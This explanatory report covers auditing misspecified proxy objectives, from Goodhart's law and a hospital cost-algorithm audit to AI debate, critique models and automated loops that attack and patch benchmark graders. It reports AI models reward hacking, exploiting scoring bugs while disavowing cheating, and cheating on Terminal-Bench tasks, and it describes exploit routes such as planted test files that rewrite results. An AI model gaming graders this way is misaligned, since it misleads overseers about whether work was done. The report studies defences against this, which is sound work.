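# Using AI to find and repair misspecified proxy objectives

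## Proxy objectives, optimisers and what an audit does

A proxy objective, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. For example, video sites use hours watched as a proxy for viewer satisfaction, and AI developers train on predicted ratings as a proxy for helpfulness. Because the proxy differs from the goal, optimising hard for it can produce excellent scores but little of what anyone wanted. Researchers have proposed using capable AI systems to examine the proxy that another process is optimising, look for places where it diverges from the goal, and suggest a better proxy. People did such audits by hand well before these proposals, and the same terms apply to both.

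### An everyday case

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe essay-grading software that at least 22 US states were using at the time. It mostly scores sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and subject-verb agreement. The true goal is what the people responsible want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here it is presumably that students write well, and the proxy is the software's score. An optimiser is any process that selects behaviour by its score on an objective, such as a student keeping the habits that raise the score and dropping the rest. Companies, markets and the training of AI models are also optimisers, and they can harm the goal without anyone intending it.

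This proxy makes two kinds of error. Computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scores well, which is a false pass, meaning full credit for work that fails the task. The software also can't assess creativity, so an inventive essay in short, plain sentences can lose marks it deserves. In the extreme case, this is a false rejection, meaning no credit for work that does the task. A proxy is misspecified if some available behaviour can raise it without serving the true goal, or if it marks down behaviour that does serve the goal.

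Anyone repairing a proxy has to watch for both false passes and false failures. Each requirement added to an essay grader to keep gibberish from passing will also fail some good essays. A false pass can also cause a false failure. Thomas and Uminsky recount how teachers and principals in several US states altered students' test scores after those scores became the main way to judge teachers. An honest teacher who inherits a class with inflated scores appears to have made the students worse, and can lose their job as a result.

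### Goodhart's law and four ways a proxy fails

The general observation is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had a stable relationship with it, and in most cases the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target. Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", appeared about two decades later. Thomas and Uminsky credit it to Strathern (1997), while the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training models with human feedback, credits Hoskin (1996).

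Neither wording explains how a measure breaks. The usual classification comes from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, who distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failure. The mechanisms often occur together, but an auditor's chance of spotting them before any optimisation begins differs a good deal from one to the next. (How bad the result gets is a separate matter, and depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.)

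**Regressional** failure is caused by noise in the measure. Suppose the measure M equals the goal G plus a random error. Selecting the candidates with the highest M then selects partly for high G and partly for favourable errors. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero, candidates with measured score m have an average true value of m × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_e²), where σ_G² and σ_e² are the variances of the goal and the error. With equal variances, half of the measured score is error on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* calls it probably the easiest to beat. Both can be right, because the shortfall never disappears but an auditor can calculate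 it in advance from a sample in which both M and G are known. In this simple model, the candidate with the highest M also still has the highest expected G.

**Extremal** failure occurs when optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design tolerance, which changes the relationship between measured speed and damage at the top of the scale. A simplified formula, such as a straight line fitted to the flat part of a curve, can fail in the same way. Advance audits are worst at detecting this kind of failure because the auditor's data come from ordinary conditions, in which the proxy works. *Embedded Agency* says that the change often comes with little or no warning. Unless somebody already knows the instrument's limits, the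 auditor has to guess them.

In **causal** failure, intervening changes the relationship. A planner who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to site windmills may build so many in one area that they change the wind and make the model wrong. An auditor can often catch this by listing what the optimiser can change and checking whether each change affects the score through its effect on the goal. This requires knowledge of the mechanism, but no data from after the intervention.

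**Adversarial** failure needs a second party with its own goals. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes how the authorities in French-colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. An auditor could have predicted this by reading the rule and asking how to get paid without killing a rat. But an auditor who has found three tricks cannot be sure there is no fourth, and the other party may search longer or be cleverer.

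*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, argues that the regressional kind is not really Goodhart's law and that several kinds are missing, many of them about the relation between a principal and the agent who works for it. The first objection has some force, since a noisy measure is inaccurate from the start, without any relationship having to break down. But an auditor has to deal with that error whatever it is called, so the four headings remain useful as a checklist.

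### Proxies in the training of AI models

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and training then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Repeated over very many attempts, this process is a strong optimiser. For a programming task, the reward usually comes from a grader, which is the tests, scripts or judging model that score an attempt. Papers often call a grader a verifier. A training environment consists of a task, the workspace in which the model attempts it, and the grader.

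No script can score how helpful an answer is. For such goals, developers use examples of human or AI judgement to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how good an output is. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that the true objective requires people to check things carefully, so the reward model's predictions serve as the proxy.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with graders that developers use to compare models. Even when a benchmark plays no part in training, a developer who keeps whichever version of a model scores best on it is still optimising for it.

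Reward hacking means earning a high score on the proxy without doing what the task asks. Thomas and Uminsky mention a reimplementation of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that learned to pass its turn forever if the rules allowed it.

OpenAI measures how hard an optimiser pushes by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the distribution of answers has moved from the model's original distribution. The simplest optimiser, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. Choosing the best of 64 answers comes to about 3.2 nats, and reaching 10 would take an n of around 60,000. In OpenAI's work on summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. The RLHF Book describes the same general pattern of improvement early in training and decline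 later. An auditor who compares the proxy with the goal only at the start of training will therefore miss the later decline.

### The three jobs of an audit

In this report, the auditor is the AI system that examines another optimiser's proxy, together with any human reviewers. Its work consists of detection, diagnosis and repair, and an auditor can be good at one of these but poor at the others.

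To detect a divergence, the auditor must show that scores do not reliably reflect the true goal, using evidence about the goal that does not come from the scores. For the essay software, experienced teachers could judge a sample of high-scoring essays. Diagnosis means finding the cause of the divergence. The vocabulary component might give credit for rare words regardless of their order, or the sample essays used to develop the software might all have been of one type. A repair based on the wrong diagnosis leaves the fault in place.

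A repair is a change to the proxy, or to the conditions in which it is measured, that is meant to bring it closer to the true goal. Until someone tests the repair, its success is only a conjecture. Testing a repaired grader requires measuring both the attack success rate, which is the share of deliberate attempts to earn full credit without doing the task that succeed, and the legitimate solve rate, which is the share of ordinary attempts that pass. Both are needed because a grader that fails every attempt has a perfect attack success rate of zero but also rejects all legitimate solutions.

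### A complete audit by hand: health costs and health needs

A well-documented audit that predates the current proposals did all three jobs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme of extra nursing and appointments for people with complex needs. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people a year. The true goal was to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The proxy was predicted medical spending in the following year, and the optimiser was the training procedure, which selected the formula that best predicted spending.

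The team had data from one large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, and separate health records containing diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. To detect a divergence, they compared patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital's system picked patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

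The team then estimated how this affected which patients were selected. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure describes an idealised algorithm in which Black and White patients with equal scores are equally healthy, and no real repair achieved it.

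With the number of chronic conditions held constant, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care and to the way patients and doctors deal with each other. An accurate prediction of cost was therefore bound to understate Black patients' need. An auditor with only cost data would have passed the algorithm, because Black and White patients at the median score went on to cost similar amounts ($5,147 and $4,995). The algorithm's inputs already excluded race, but this did not prevent the problem.

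Spending depends on access to care as well as on illness, so in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms this looks like a metric with an additional cause that its designers ignored. The case was favourable for an auditor because nobody had gamed the measure and the error was plain in ordinary patients' records.

For the repair, the team kept the training method and changed the target. They trained three new predictors on two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third.

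| Target of the predictor | Black share of highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting health instead of cost made the predictions of cost somewhat less accurate but nearly doubled the Black share of the group. Doctors' discretion had a much smaller effect on that share. The patients the hospital enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of risk score.

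The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess to 7,758, an 84% reduction in the proxy's error. In 2019 the collaborators were still planning to put a better predictor into use, and they had not measured whether any patient's health improved.

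The replacement target is also a proxy, because a chronic condition enters the records only if a patient sees a doctor who diagnoses it. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the 2019 comparison understates the gap. Two of the same researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, had encountered this problem in 2017. According to Thomas and Uminsky's summary of that work, a model meant to predict strokes had largely picked out people who use a lot of health care.

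Software can now do part of this work. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) applies a tool called AEquity to the same case. The paper reports that a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to expose the biased target and help select a better one. However, the candidates were the same three targets, and the tool needed patient data already labelled with each of them.

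Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the fault, explain it and test a remedy because they had a record of patients' health that did not come from the cost prediction. Such records are scarce for the proxies used in AI training. The tests in a programming environment are often the only evidence of whether a program does what the task asks. Human judgement is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), a study of what happens when training optimises too hard against a reward model, used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. The experimenters could compare the proxy with the goal exactly because they had built the goal themselves.

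## The proposals, and why a capable AI should find hidden failures

An auditor with no separate record of the true goal must infer it from other sources. Since 2017 researchers have suggested several: the situations a designer had in mind while writing the proxy, human judges with AI assistants, a debate between two AI systems, and the wording of a task together with a few solutions known to be good. The early proposals were mostly attempts to give a model a better objective from the start. The search-and-repair loops of 2026 instead take an existing grader and attack it to find its failures.

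### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, and her reward works well on them. If the robot later meets lava, to which her reward assigns an arbitrary value, it may drive straight in. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence of what she wants rather than as the definition. This assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward the more she values the behaviour it produces on the training maps.

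The reward for a route ξ is w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts features of the route, such as squares of dirt crossed, and w holds a weight for each feature. Write p for the weights the designer wrote down, w for the weights she really wants, M for the training environment, and φ̄(p) for the average feature counts of the routes a robot takes in M when it optimises p. The likelihood that she writes p is

P(p | w, M) ∝ exp(β w·φ̄(p)),

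where a larger β means that the method assumes a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is how probable each candidate w is once the robot has seen p:

P(w | p, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̄(p)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̄(q)) dq.

P(w) is the prior, and the integral runs over every proxy q the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) keeps the method from favouring weights that assign high reward to all behaviour. Computing Z(w) exactly is impractical because each q requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample some proxies or treat the behaviour produced by the designer's proxy as if she had demonstrated it, in which case β acts as the number of demonstrations.

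A small example with invented numbers shows where the caution comes from. Suppose the target is worth 10, each square of dirt is worth −1, and the training maps have determined both weights. No training route crosses lava, so the lava count in φ̄ is zero for every proxy. The lava weight therefore drops out of the numerator and Z(w), and its posterior equals its prior. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to −20, 0 and +20. The robot can take a shortcut over three squares of dirt and one of lava, or a detour over eight squares of dirt.

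| True weight of lava | Value of the shortcut | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −13 | 2 |
| 0 | 7 | 2 |
| +20 | 27 | 2 |

A robot that reads the proxy literally takes lava to be worth 0 and chooses the shortcut. A robot that is uncertain about lava's value but maximises expected reward also chooses the shortcut, because it still averages 7. The uncertain robot chooses the detour only if it plans for the worst case, in which the shortcut is worth −13 and the detour 2. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, lists several ways to plan for the worst case, such as taking it for each state or for a whole route.

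In the original experiments, robots that planned this way avoided lava far more reliably than literal ones. They also coped with a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed on every training map but disagreed about lava, and the cautious robots headed for the target that both sensors recognised. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted terrain into known types. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robots. The cautious robots had to infer the designer's wishes from terrain that the classifier had already sorted, which made it harder to tell where the reward was uncertain.

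The robot works out that the designer's tests could not have revealed what she thinks of lava, without ever learning that lava is dangerous. This is useful against extremal failure. The drawback, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that the robot would still have gone around the strange square if it had held gold worth 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key. They also warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

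A more serious limit for auditing is the assumption, restated in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), that the designer's proxy leads to approximately optimal behaviour in training. The hospital software in the previous section violated this assumption, because predicted cost failed on ordinary patients in the data it came from. Inverse reward design would have treated the resulting selections as evidence of what the hospital wanted, and a larger β would have increased the confidence in that wrong conclusion. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) drops the assumption and learns a correction from people's choices between pairs of behaviours.

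### Recursive reward modelling and debate

People can supply such choices only if they can tell which behaviour is better. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method for tasks where they can't. People first train an agent on a task simple enough for them to judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge the next agent, which works on a harder task, and so on. To help a person judge an agent that writes fantasy novels, other agents might summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, each of which is easier than writing the book.

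The scheme works only if a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and if, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that checking a bare yes-or-no answer may be no easier than finding it, although checking usually becomes easier if the answer comes with an explanation. The person must also divide the evaluation without leaving anything out, because the new agent may change any neglected aspect of the outcome arbitrarily. The researchers suggest having one agent propose the division and another look for omissions. In 2018, it was an open question whether small errors by early assistants would grow into large ones later.

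*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the chain of assistants with an opponent. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge needs to follow only this one line of argument, since a competent opponent would have attacked any weaker point.

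Complexity theory shows how much an opponent could add. If the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, a single agent can convince it only of answers that have a short, checkable proof (the class NP). With polynomially many turns and perfect play, debate reaches PSPACE, which covers everything computable with a polynomial amount of memory. For example, to check a claimed count of the primes below 2ⁿ, the claimant splits the range in half and gives a count for each half. The opponent picks the half with the wrong count, the claimant splits that half again, and after about n rounds the judge tests a single number. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. In their one experiment, the judge was a classifier identifying handwritten digits. Letting agents argue over which six pixels to reveal raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

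A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, one of them false, and the honest debater may be unable to find the false one even when sure that it exists. This obfuscated arguments problem, identified in 2020, is hidden when debaters are assumed to play perfectly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) constructs protocols in which the honest side wins with a bounded amount of computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the opponent put a probability on each subclaim instead of finding the false one, which works for problems whose decompositions are stable enough. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, so it still requires stable decompositions.

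Experiments with human and AI judges give debate some support. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes them as showing that judges do better with two debaters than with a single adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. However, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can answer honestly and still use the transcript to disclose information it shouldn't.

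### Models that write critiques

A simpler way for a model to help is to point out what is wrong with an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of short texts. People with access to these critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

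McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to programming answers that OpenAI used in training. To establish what a good critique should contain, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and record each one. Contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries. The resulting model, CriticGPT, caught many more of these bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each example. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated "flawless". Since developers train reward models on such ratings, finding errors in them comes close to auditing a proxy.

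CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. When an auditor invents faults, repairs based on its reports will reject valid work. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and made fewer false claims, which is a reason to keep a person in the audit.

### Search-and-repair loops

The systems of 2026 produce an attempt that earns the reward, whereas a critic only says that something looks wrong. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark computes its scores and which data the tested model can influence, search for eight known types of flaw, and then build an exploit. The exploit has to run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model under test. A second agent can patch the flaws BenchJack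 finds, and then the search starts again.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) build repair into the method from the start. They move the grader into a separate workspace and copy in only the files the task is supposed to produce. A "hacker" model that can read the grader's source then looks for exploits, and a "fixer" model proposes a patch. The patch must pass a review, and the patched grader must accept a set of known good solutions and let a new solver pass the task without help. This last test guards against a grader that accepts only the old solutions and rejects new ones.

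Five arguments suggest that audits of this kind should find failures people miss. Each depends on premises that can fail.

### An exploit is easier to confirm than to find

Finding an exploit may take thousands of attempts, but confirming one takes a single run of the grader. An unreliable auditor can therefore still be useful, provided that someone checks its finds. Saunders and colleagues make the same point about bugs in code. Wang and colleagues build BenchJack around this point because, in their words, it is "hard to verify findings but easy to verify scores".

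A high score is evidence of an exploit only if something else shows that the task was not done. BenchJack avoids this problem by generating exploits that don't attempt the task, so any credit they earn is undeserved. This works well for crude failures, but an attempt that completes most of the task and fakes the rest needs a judge. Zeng and colleagues use a model as the judge, so the model's mistakes become mistakes in the audit.

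*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) isolates the problem in a toy task. A small model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. During training the reward rose while correctness fell, and accepted answers earned the same reward whether they were fully correct or only ended correctly. When the experimenters also audited accepted answers independently, correctness reached 97.2%, and auditing only a quarter of them still gave 95.2%. So checking a fraction of the answers independently can be enough, at least where correct answers have an exact definition, but for an essay or a research plan the check itself is the hardest part.

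The argument is also stronger for false passes than for false rejections. To confirm a false rejection, the auditor must know that the rejected work is good, and it can't learn this by running the grader again.

### The defender can read the grader and act first

A developer has the grader's source code and can examine it before training begins, whereas the optimiser often has access only to the task. Reading the source can expose a fault before any model exploits it. For instance, the programming benchmark SWE-bench restores known test files but leaves in place new files that a model creates. These can include a file that the testing software loads automatically and that can rewrite the results. Monitoring can find such a fault only after a model has exploited it, and may miss it even then.

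Access to a grader's source code makes it much easier to find ways to cheat. After the repairs by Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 could still cheat on 17.6% of tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, without the source and on 71.6% with it. The gap also indicates how much protection the defender loses if the source leaks or a model infers it. Source access helps less with other proxies. A reward model has no readable rule for what it rewards, and an auditor who reads the definition of "hours watched" learns little about whether viewers are satisfied.

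Auditing the grader before training has advantages, but it also gives the optimiser a fixed target. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's predicted reward rose while its actual game score collapsed. They recommend continuing to collect human feedback during training. An early audit is therefore most useful if the developer can also repair the grader later.

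### Search scales with computing power

Wang and colleagues turned their list of flaws into a checklist of 30 questions, but applying it by hand takes more work with every new benchmark and revision. An automated search can run on thousands of tasks at once, and a developer can extend it by paying for more computation. Zeng and colleagues keep the model fixed and increase the number of rounds, which matters because blocking one exploit often leaves others. One task they examined could be beaten with any one of fake packages, fake processes or fake programs.

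This argument holds only if the extra attempts keep finding new exploits, including those the optimiser will eventually find. The loop stops when the hacker fails to find an exploit within its budget, which is weak evidence that none remain. Suppose an exploit turns up in one attempt in 1,000. Then 100 independent attempts have about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). A training run of 100,000 attempts would produce it about 100 times at the original rate, and each reward would make it more likely to recur.

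In practice, attempts by one model are also far from independent. Repeating the same prompt may explore the same few ideas, so 100 failed attempts can be worth far fewer than 100 separate tests. In terms of complexity theory, an exploit is a short proof that a grader is faulty, but there is generally no equally short proof that no exploit exists. More computation improves the search, but finding nothing still doesn't prove that the grader is sound.

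### A language model knows much of what people usually mean

Older optimisers had no information about a score's purpose. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want from software, schools and hospitals, so it can compare a proxy with its likely purpose. This helps only if the model has learned what people usually want, it applies that knowledge in its audits, and the developer wants something similar.

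AI models do seem to have the knowledge needed to recognise these failures. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that models exploited scoring bugs even though they showed awareness that users would not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. Although this behaviour is a problem when models are optimising, the finding is moderately encouraging for their use as auditors, because a direct question can bring out knowledge they did not act on.

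A model's critiques may not include everything it knows about a flaw. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models recognise a flawed answer with how well they can say what is wrong with it. They found no clear trend of models' ability to explain flaws catching up with their ability to recognise them as models grew, which suggests that larger models still have relevant knowledge they don't put into critiques.

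A model also can't recover a wish that nobody recorded. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a prompt as a lossy version of the user's intention, which also includes the alternatives the user has rejected and why. Two companies could give the same instruction and want different things because of an incident that only one of them remembers. General knowledge helps an auditor see that medical spending differs from medical need, but the auditor has to ask how a particular hospital wants to weigh a patient's current illness against the risk of future complications.

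### Auditors improve as models do

If finding flaws is a general skill, every better model will also be a better auditor without extra research. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques and were generally better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. McAleese and colleagues found that larger critics missed fewer bugs. They estimated that matching the gain from CriticGPT's special training through size alone would take about 30 times as much pre-training computation, so training auditors deliberately can help more than waiting for the next model.

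But the optimiser improves over the same period, so what matters is the difference between its ability and the auditor's. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) examined whether models could explain the gap between a grader and the real task when directly asked. In one environment, visible hacking appeared only in models large enough to show this understanding. The skill that helps a model audit a grader therefore also helps it exploit one. However, models with more of this understanding don't always hack more. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B scored highest on it among the models compared at its size, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models.

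In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how often oversight succeeds when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They measured the gap in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven, and allowed trusted models to oversee stronger ones in several steps. With a 400-point gap, oversight succeeded in 51.7% of cases in a debate game but only 10.0% in a game of finding hidden backdoors in code. The rates were lower still for stronger systems.

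An overseer has fewer advantages in these games than in a grader audit, where it can read the grader's source, take its time and test each repair before the optimiser runs. A developer can also use its best current model to prepare graders for the next one, which keeps the capability gap between auditor and optimiser to roughly one generation. Zeng and colleagues tested nearly this arrangement and found that repairs by a weaker model made stronger models cheat much less often but did not eliminate the cheating.

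## Why a corrected objective is still a proxy

According to the regress objection, no auditor will be good enough to remove all the cheating a repair leaves in place, because whatever it writes to replace a faulty proxy is another proxy. An auditor can't look up the true goal, so it relies on text about what people want, data on past outcomes and its own judgement. Wherever these mislead it, the optimiser has something new to exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) asks "Who will guard the guards?" and warns that automated defences may game their own objectives, and that the models they oversee may game the defences.

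The objection depends on five premises:

- Error: the auditor knows the true goal only through text, data and its own judgement, so its repaired proxy ranks some available behaviour wrongly.
- Fixed target: the optimiser treats the repaired proxy as its whole objective.
- Pressure: it optimises hard enough to find the wrongly ranked behaviour.
- Delay: nobody corrects the proxy again before that behaviour takes over.
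- Harm: the behaviour is bad enough to cancel the benefit of the repair.

The error premise is false for tasks with an exact definition, such as the digit-replacement task in the previous section, where passing a full check is the same as achieving the goal. It is hard to deny for essays, patient care and research plans.

### A repair under light and heavy optimisation

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a simple model of an imperfect reward. The reward for an output z is

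r(z) = α q(z) + (1 − α) s(z),

where q is true quality, s is a spurious feature that happens to earn reward, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on quality. Training with human feedback usually raises expected reward while charging a penalty λ for each nat of Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's starting distribution π₀. At the best trade-off, r(z) − λ ln(π(z)/π₀(z)) has the same value for every output, because otherwise shifting a little probability from one output to another would improve the total. Solving for π, the model's new distribution over outputs (its policy), gives

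π(z) ∝ π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/λ).

A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. An extra 0.1 of reward multiplies an output's odds relative to another output by about 7 at λ = 0.05 and by about 148 at λ = 0.02.

Suppose a model has three possible outputs: A, which is good, and B and C, which are bad. An auditor notices that the proxy scores B above A and adds a check that ranks A above B. C happens to satisfy the new check.

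| Output | Starting probability | Old proxy | Repaired proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.899 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B (bad) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C (bad) | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The formula then gives these shares of the model's outputs:

| Training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Old proxy, λ = 0.05 | 14.1% | 85.9% | under 0.01% |
| Repaired proxy, λ = 0.05 | 94.1% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
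| Old proxy, λ = 0.02 | 0.04% | 99.96% | under 0.01% |
| Repaired proxy, λ = 0.02 | 3.9% | under 0.01% | 96.1% |

The repair clearly succeeds at λ = 0.05, but C dominates at λ = 0.02. At that setting, the repaired proxy still produces more good outputs than the old one, but a developer would do far better to train on neither. If C does more damage than B, the repair has made matters worse.

These scores fit Gans's formula with α = 0.2 if quality is 1 for A and 0 for the others. The repair kept α at 0.2 but changed the spurious feature, which fell from 0.75 to 0.5 for B and rose from 0.375 to 1 for C.

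Another way to measure the repair is by how much pressure, defined as 1/λ, the proxy can take before a bad output becomes more likely than A. This happens when λ drops below about 0.091 under the old proxy and about 0.029 under the repaired one, so the repaired proxy withstands roughly three times the pressure. That may still be too little. At λ = 0.02, a bad output is already more likely than A, though the policy has moved only about 6.5 nats from its starting point, less than the 10 or so that were typical in OpenAI's summarisation work.

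A higher α reduces the problem but does not remove it. In Gans's example, α is 0.6 and three outputs have quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, with starting probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The rare third output has the highest reward (0.64, against 0.62 and 0.48) because its spurious feature is 1.0, against 0.2 and 0.3 for the other two. Before training, reward and quality are positively correlated. By the formula, average quality rises from 0.743 to about 0.86 at λ = 0.05, then falls towards 0.4 as λ shrinks further and probability concentrates on the worst output. An auditor who checked the correlation, or tested the proxy under moderate optimisation, would have approved it.

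### The auditor overrates the repair it picks

An auditor usually compares several candidate repairs. Choosing the one that looks best introduces a further error, because the auditor will tend to overrate it even if the estimate for each candidate is unbiased. Suppose that N candidates are equally good, and that the auditor's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by about 1.5σ for N = 10 and 2.5σ for N = 100.

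If the candidates differ in true quality, some of the winner's lead is real. If their true quality varies as much as the auditor's errors, the overestimate falls to about 1.1σ for 10 candidates and 1.8σ for 100, and the winner is better than the average candidate by the same amounts. Searching through more candidates is therefore still worthwhile, but the auditor should not trust the winning score. A second test gives an unbiased estimate if its errors are independent of the first test's. Asking the same model again won't ensure this, because it may well repeat its errors.

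Assuming that errors are normally distributed is also generous. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* observes that an expert can ordinarily judge a research proposal well, but not if it contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Errors of that kind don't behave like independent noise. The figures above are therefore reasonable when nobody wrote the candidates to impress the auditor, but too low when an optimiser writes them. An AI auditor trained to propose repairs that reviewers approve is such an optimiser, with approval as its proxy.

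### Goodhart's curse and the nearest unblocked strategy

The same selection effect arises when the optimiser chooses the outputs. *Goodhart's Curse* sets out the argument, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, coined the name. People with true values V try to convey them to a powerful AI, which ends up with a utility function U. Even if U is locally an unbiased estimate of V, maximising U selects for outcomes where U exceeds V, because overestimating V raises U. An auditor can therefore be right on average about everything it examined but wrong about whatever the optimiser chooses. In the three-output example, the repaired proxy is badly wrong on only one ordinary output in a thousand.

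In the simple regressional case, the top-scoring option is still the best available choice. But the curse does serious harm when large errors are concentrated among the highest scores, as with C.

Yudkowsky's second argument is about patches. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a site that explained ideas in AI alignment, describes a decision criterion that ranks X as the best action. The designers dislike X, so they add a penalty P to exclude it. The next-best action may then be X′, the option most similar to X that doesn't trigger P. For example, a developer who stops an essay grader from rewarding random strings of rare words might then get grammatical nonsense that uses the same words.

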